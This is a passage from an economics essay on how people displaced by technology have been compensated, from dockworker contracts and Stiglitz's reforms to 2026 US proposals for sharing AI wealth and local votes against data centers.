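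Railroad workers got protection that was stronger in some ways. A 1965 agreement covering nearly 300,000 of them limited job cuts to 6% a year, and the companies mostly had to wait for people to leave. When Amtrak took over passenger trains in 1971, federal law required fair terms for displaced workers. The approved plan gave them full pay for up to six years, minus anything they earned elsewhere. Workers who lost their jobs to imports have never had protection close to this, probably in part because they could not halt the country's freight.

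### The 2025 port contract

East and Gulf Coast dockworkers in the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days in October 2024 and won a promise of a 62% raise over six years. They then spent months arguing with employers about automation. Members approved the final contract in February 2025 with nearly 99% in favor, according to Fortune (2025). The top hourly wage will rise from $39 to $63.

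The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those "devoid of human interaction", until it expires in September 2030, Supply Chain Dive (2025) reports. Other new technology needs the union's agreement or an arbitrator's approval. Employers must add one job for every semi-automated crane, including those already in use. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that even with these jobs, semi-automated cranes need fewer workers than traditional ones, and that the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its 116.

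In 1960 the West Coast union sold its restrictions for a fixed sum, before its members knew how much containers would save. The ILA kept its restrictions and still got a large raise. ILA members also receive a royalty on each ton of container cargo, which grows with trade. Employers had partly capped that royalty but will now pay it on the full tonnage.

The deal appears to leave both the union and the employers better off than the previous contract did, and the employers avoided another strike. A deal that allowed full automation and compensated the dockworkers might have produced a larger total gain, but the dockworkers would have had to trust a promise to keep paying them after their jobs were gone. Importers and their customers, who will bear some of the cost of slower automation, had no vote on the deal.

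### Two small reforms that passed

Stiglitz's failed plans include the one for the public dams, but he also describes two changes that went through and harmed almost nobody. The first simplified pensions. Tax rules meant to stop executives from taking most of the benefit had made pension plans expensive for small firms to run, so the reform offered a standard plan that spared them most of the paperwork.

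Unions had wanted stricter fairness rules, but those rules discouraged employers from offering any pension. Stiglitz suspects that the reform passed because people eventually recognized this and because the unions had grown weaker. He did not expect it to reverse the decline in coverage among low-paid workers.

The second was a government bond whose payments rise with inflation. Some officials worried that inflation would increase the government's interest bill, and never accepted that it would also increase tax revenue. Others feared that the bonds would weaken the government's resolve to fight inflation. The Treasury also asked bond traders for advice, and the traders considered similar British bonds a failure because people held them for retirement, which left traders with few commissions. The first American issue, in January 1997, was a great success. Even a reform with hardly any losers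 had met years of resistance, some of it from advisers with a small stake in the outcome.

### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | Main potential losers | Their power to stop the change | What protected them | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's dual track | Users of cheap planned goods, state workers | Some, mostly through officials and state firms | Continued state enforcement, which later weakened | Very large |
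| West Coast docks, 1960 | Registered longshoremen | Strong | A fund, arbitration and the threat of a strike | Large |
| East Coast ports, 2025 | Union dockworkers | Strong | A six-year contract, arbitration and the threat of a strike | Uncertain |
| Simpler pensions | Almost nobody | Weak | Little needed | Small |
| Inflation-indexed bonds | Bond traders, slightly | Enough to cause delay | Little needed | Small |

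In the three larger cases, everyone knew who might lose, at least some of those people could cause serious trouble, and they received compensation while they still could. If employers had stopped paying into the 1960 fund, the longshoremen could have stopped loading ships. China's state workers lost their protection once the economy depended less on the firms that employed them. B men had no vote from the start and got nothing, much like the British weavers, whose consent the mill owners did not need.

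A large gain makes compensation affordable but does not guarantee it. The power loom also produced a large gain, and the people who lost from it were not compensated. Good design isn't enough either, because Stiglitz's plan for the dams also had a dual-track design, but the customers it protected did not trust the government's promise and were able to resist. People who can stop a change may therefore win compensation or block the change altogether, depending largely on whether they believe the offer.

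These cases cannot show how often such arrangements succeed, since people wrote about them largely because they succeeded. The Bureau of Labor Statistics chose its examples partly because they were "outstanding" settlements, and Stiglitz presents his two successes before what he calls a long list of failures. Some cases are also hard to classify. Stiglitz's colleagues got a provision into the 1996 farm law that allowed export subsidies to be auctioned, but by 1998 officials had issued no rules to implement it.

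A fair count would start with every proposal that could have benefited all sides and record what happened to each. The survey of American oil fields comes closer to this than any of the cases above, because it included the fields where owners never agreed.

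## AI: proposals to share the gains and the incentives around them

The West Coast longshoremen won compensation because employers needed their consent. AI could produce gains large enough to compensate many workers, but it could also make employers less dependent on them. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, work out when compensation is economically possible. They say economists set themselves "too easy a goal" if they show only that progress could make everybody better off, without showing how.

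### When a machine can do any worker's job

In their model, a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker. Output depends on capital (K), such as buildings and ordinary equipment, and on the total number of human workers (H) and machine workers (M):

Y = F(K, H + M)

Humans and machines earn the same wage, which equals what one more worker would add to output. Each new machine worker makes labor more plentiful, so the wage falls and the return on capital rises. Apart from what the new machine earns, the owners of existing capital gain exactly what existing labor loses.

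Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital (K) and 100 human workers (H), and its output is the square root of K × (H + M), where M is the number of machine workers. Then 44 machine workers arrive.

| | Before the machines | Machines arrive | Capital also grows by 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | 100 | 120 | 144 |
| **Human wages** | 50 | 41.7 | 50 |
| **Income of capital owners** | 50 | 60 | 72 |
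| **Income of machine owners** | 0 | 18.3 | 22 |

When the machines arrive, workers lose 8.3 and capital owners gain 10 without doing anything new. A tax of 8.3 on that windfall would restore workers' income and still leave capital owners ahead. The tax would not discourage investment, because it would fall on investments the owners have already made. In practice, the government would have to distinguish old capital from new, and investors would have to believe that it won't tax the next windfall the same way.

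If capital can grow along with the number of machines, wages recover without any tax, although workers' share of income falls from 50% to 35%. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, its owners eventually collect the gains and real wages fall. The government could still compensate workers by taxing land, since the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land.

Where direct payments are impossible, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest changing other rules. Shorter patent terms would bring prices down sooner, though they might slow innovation. Workers could also own shares in companies, so that their income rises with profits.

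Compensation is not always possible in the model. If taxes and transfers waste enough output, workers may lose whatever the government does. Everyone can lose if markets work badly enough. The paper's possible example is the Great Depression, when better farming methods drove down crop prices, farmers could not borrow to move to the cities, and city workers then lost customers in the countryside.

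Korinek and Stiglitz leave a full analysis of the politics to others, but they doubt that workers would believe innovators who promised to support them once the innovators were rich enough. They point out that sharing the gains would help innovators as a group avoid a backlash, but each innovator has little reason to pay for it.

### Jobs, pay and profits so far

The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly, and pay hardly changed.

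Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies slowed their hiring after the pandemic. The same pattern appears in the paper's data without those companies, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Broader studies find much smaller effects. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale reported no discernible disruption in the American labor market as a whole since ChatGPT appeared. In March 2026, Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reported no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, though they saw tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people for those jobs.

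Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot use in Denmark with official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects on either larger than about 1%. Executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years.

These findings are compatible, since a fall in entry-level hiring can be serious for new graduates while barely affecting the national total. But most of the data come from before companies could buy the much more capable AI agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the next few years.

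Some of AI's suppliers have already made large gains. The chipmaker Nvidia's annual profit rose from $4.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to about $120 billion three years later, but many companies that develop AI still lose money. Labor's share of American business output reached a record low in 2025, but it had been falling since about 2000, so AI can't explain most of the decline.

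### If owners no longer need workers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that companies and governments look after ordinary people mostly because they profit from people's work or fear losing power. If AI does the work, companies have less reason to pay people, and governments have less reason to educate them.

In the packing plant, the prospect of a strike that would cost the owner $200,000 a year raised the workers' payment from nothing to $100,000. If AI could run the plant during a strike, the strike would cost the owner nothing and the payment would fall to zero, even though the machine would be as profitable as before and the owner could still afford to pay.

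Workers still have this power in some places. In May 2026, union members at Samsung Electronics planned an 18-day strike but suspended it after South Korean officials intervened at the last minute, according to *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026). The country's deputy prime minister linked the dispute to the question of how to share AI's wealth.

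In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument to the state. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and rulers have had to worry that soldiers might refuse orders. A government that collects its revenue from AI companies and uses AI for policing would depend much less on its citizens. People might keep their living standards while losing influence, or might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and other necessities.

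Both works compare this future with countries that depend on oil. Equatorial Guinea and Oman both had long-ruling autocrats and resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to how seriously rulers feared a revolt.

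The comparison supports the argument that wealth alone doesn't make rulers generous. It also shows that a government can provide good public services without depending on its people's taxes. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would make revolts much easier to prevent, so future rulers would have less to fear than Oman's did.

### Votes

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think such forecasts repeat Marx's mistake. Marx expected industrial capitalism to impoverish workers, but wages rose and democratic governments built welfare states. Goldstein and Salib expect markets and democracy to keep adapting, though they accept that institutions may need radical changes.

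Their history is right, but it doesn't show that votes were enough, because the people who voted for welfare states were also needed as workers and soldiers. Retired people are better evidence that votes can be enough. American companies don't need their labor, yet Congress spends more than a trillion dollars a year on their pensions and medical care. Retirees vote in large numbers, and younger people support these programs partly because they expect to use them.

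Evidence from countries that found oil also gives some support to the argument from votes. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, a stable democracy long before it found oil, now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

A country with strong elections therefore seems much safer than the leverage argument alone implies. The remaining danger is that people could lose effective control of their government after losing their economic power, when that control would be harder to win back.

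### Customers and owners

*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes former labor secretary Robert Reich, who hopes AI leaders will realize they need customers with money. But that need gives an individual company little reason to provide that money, because most of the extra sales would go to other firms, as in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

The argument isn't much stronger for owners as a group. If they give the public $100 and the public spends it on their goods, they have given the goods away. That may still pay if their factories would otherwise stand idle. But companies could instead build data centers, sell to one another or make luxuries for rich people.

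*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects more directly that if wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are still human. Even if AI systems earned income, governments could tax it and give people the money. According to the essay, economic power could become very concentrated, but humans would probably not all lose control as long as AI systems do what their owners intend. This may not reassure most people, since the poorer half of American households own only about 1% of stocks.

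Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to make inequality grow without end, because rich people save more and nothing would force down the return on their savings. In the past, a growing stock of machines needed workers to operate it, which raised wages. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* replies that most estimates show firms cannot easily replace workers with capital. Those estimates are a good reason to doubt that the process has begun, but they come from economies whose machines could not do most jobs. *Dos Capital* points out that the forecast also assumes governments do little to redistribute wealth.

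### Cheap goods and a small share

Cheaper goods would help people even if their wages didn't rise, but low prices are a poor substitute for income when land stays scarce. Suppose a household earns $50,000 and spends $15,000 of it on housing. If rent doubles and everything else halves in price, the same purchases cost $47,500, leaving the household slightly better off. If its income also falls to $25,000, it can't pay the $30,000 rent.

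A very fast-growing economy would make it much easier to protect people's incomes. American workers receive roughly 60% of national income. The table shows the share that, after ten years of growth, would give them the same total income as today.

| Growth per year | Size of the economy after ten years | Share needed to match today's wages |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 times today's | 49% |
| 20% | 6.2 times today's | 10% |
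| 30% | 13.8 times today's | 4% |

Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* attributes the faster growth rates to Silicon Valley optimists. If they are right, a modest tax could eventually keep everyone at least as well off as today. But people may lose their jobs in the first few years, when the economy is not yet much larger and the necessary tax would be high. Even when sharing the gains is affordable, it isn't guaranteed. Equatorial Guinea's rulers, for example, could have afforded to share more of their oil money than they did.

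### The American proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders released a bill to put half the stock of leading AI companies into a public fund (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). That summer, Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee proposed a tax on tokens, the small units of data that AI models process (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly introduced a third bill in September (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026).

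Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have made less detailed suggestions.

| | Who would pay | Who would receive | What might make it last | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanders** | AI companies with over $200 million in annual sales, once, in stock | Everyone, through dividends, housing, education and health care | The public owns the stock and the fund can't sell it | Introduced; no co-sponsors by late September |
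| **Casar** | Major AI companies | People hired for construction, child care and elder care | Tax rates rise automatically with unemployment | Introduced |
| **Kelly** | Large technology companies, through three taxes | Unemployed people, trainees and small businesses | A separate fund with its own taxes | Introduced; no co-sponsors by late September |
| **Amodei** | AI companies or people with capital gains | People who need long-term income support, possibly everyone | Not specified | Idea |
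| **Altman** | Not specified | Every citizen, through a share of AI wealth or computing power | Citizens would hold a stake | Idea |

None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Whether the money would arrive

Sanders expects his fund to be worth about $7 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is about $1,000 per American. But the fund could not sell stock, so the money would have to come from dividends. Since the fund would own half the shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, more than all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2024. According to Roll Call, Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

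Public ownership avoids one weakness of a promise to share future profits, because the government would already hold the stock, but it would not protect the annual payment. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the state constitution protects the fund's principal. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state supreme court upheld the cut. An ordinary act of Congress would give Sanders's dividend even less protection.

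The levy also isn't a Pareto improvement on today's situation, since it would take half of the shareholders' stake. Shareholders might still accept it if they believed it would prevent a larger political backlash. Sanders would also give the public voting shares so that it could block harmful decisions. A seven-member board, appointed by the president with the Senate's approval, would cast those votes. A government that owned half the industry might protect workers, or it might become more interested in the industry's profits.

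Casar's tax would start at 2% of the value of a company's tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is larger. At the 3% rate, $100 billion in revenue would yield $3 billion, or about $9 per American. The rates would rise once unemployment exceeded 5%, so Congress would not have to negotiate a new tax during a crisis. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work or take worse jobs, as many American factory workers did after imports from China grew.

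The token tax's starting rate would do little to slow automation. In the seven-firm example, the tax that corrected the firms' incentives was as large as the cost of the AI. A token tax would also apply equally to software that replaces a nurse and software that helps one.

Kelly's bill is aimed most directly at people who lose their jobs. It would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks. A worker who had earned $50,000 a year would receive $18,750, instead of $12,500 at half pay. The higher benefit would cover 27% of the $70,000 that such a worker typically loses over the 20 years after a layoff in a strong economy, up from 18%. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and would have to repay that money from its taxes on digital advertising, AI use and "excess profits".

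The three bills involve a trade-off between reaching everyone and replacing large losses. A payment to all Americans would give almost every voter a reason to defend it, but $1,000 a year is small compared with a lost career. Larger payments to displaced workers would help them more but would have fewer defenders, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did when Congress let it lapse.

Amodei proposes long-term income support if AI causes a large, permanent fall in the demand for labor. This condition avoids creating an expensive program for a problem that might not occur. But if Congress waits for proof before acting, workers may by then have less power to demand the money. A law with an automatic trigger, like the one in Casar's bill, would reduce this risk.

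Altman used to favor a basic income. In May 2026, he said fixed cash payments alone would not be enough and suggested giving people a stake in AI wealth or a share of computing power, according to Knight. Computing power might be worth a lot, but its price has fallen quickly in the past, and a person can't pay rent with it unless somebody will buy it. OpenAI has separately proposed a public wealth fund that would include citizens who own no investments.

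President Donald Trump has also said that the public could receive "pieces" of AI companies. The general idea has unusually broad support, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the taxes or public ownership plans in Congress.

### Many supporters and no co-sponsors

Sanders's plan is much more popular with the public than with senators. Tilo reports that in a Verasight poll of 1,690 American adults, 69% supported the stock transfer, and 64% did when the question mentioned Sanders. Three months after Sanders released the bill, it had no co-sponsors.

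The poll probably overstates how many people would support the plan after a long campaign against it. Respondents can support an idea in a survey without giving anything up, and many may not have thought about how the plan would affect their own retirement savings. The issue also may not decide many votes yet. In a Gallup survey in August 2026, 27% of respondents worried that technology could soon make their jobs obsolete.

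AI companies and their investors have the advantages Mancur Olson described, because they are few and have a lot at stake. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main aim is to limit AI regulation, especially by the states. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports more regulation.

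These groups have mostly fought over safety rules, so their spending is not direct evidence that the industry opposes sharing its profits. But the spending gives politicians a reason to be careful. Sanders told reporters that AI companies' ability to spend against their opponents made it harder to talk with their executives.

### Towns that voted against data centers

People who live near a proposed data center can sometimes stop it through a local vote, a form of power that most workers lack. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centers in nearly every case, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. According to the news site Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

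Opponents of data centers worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. These problems mostly affect people nearby, while the users and shareholders who benefit may live anywhere. Data centers also employ few people once they are built.

Data centers can bring in a lot of property tax, which Loudoun County, Virginia, has used to keep its tax rate on homes down. Some developers have also offered compensation. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centers from raising other customers' bills, to replace more water than it used, and not to ask towns for property tax reductions. But many states have attracted data centers by exempting their equipment from sales tax, which leaves less money for the public.

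The overall results don't show how much each town would have received, so some voters may have rejected a good offer and others may have had none. Even a generous offer can be hard to trust, because the local government may spend the tax revenue far from the site, and state regulators, who are not party to the deal, set most electricity rates.

A vote against a data center could still lead to a better deal. In terms of the Coase theorem, the vote gives residents a right that the developer can try to buy, perhaps with guaranteed discounts on electricity bills. But the developer can also look for a town that asks for less. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a national tax on data centers, which developers would find harder to avoid by moving to another town. However, some of the revenue would go to workers displaced by AI instead of the data centers' neighbors.
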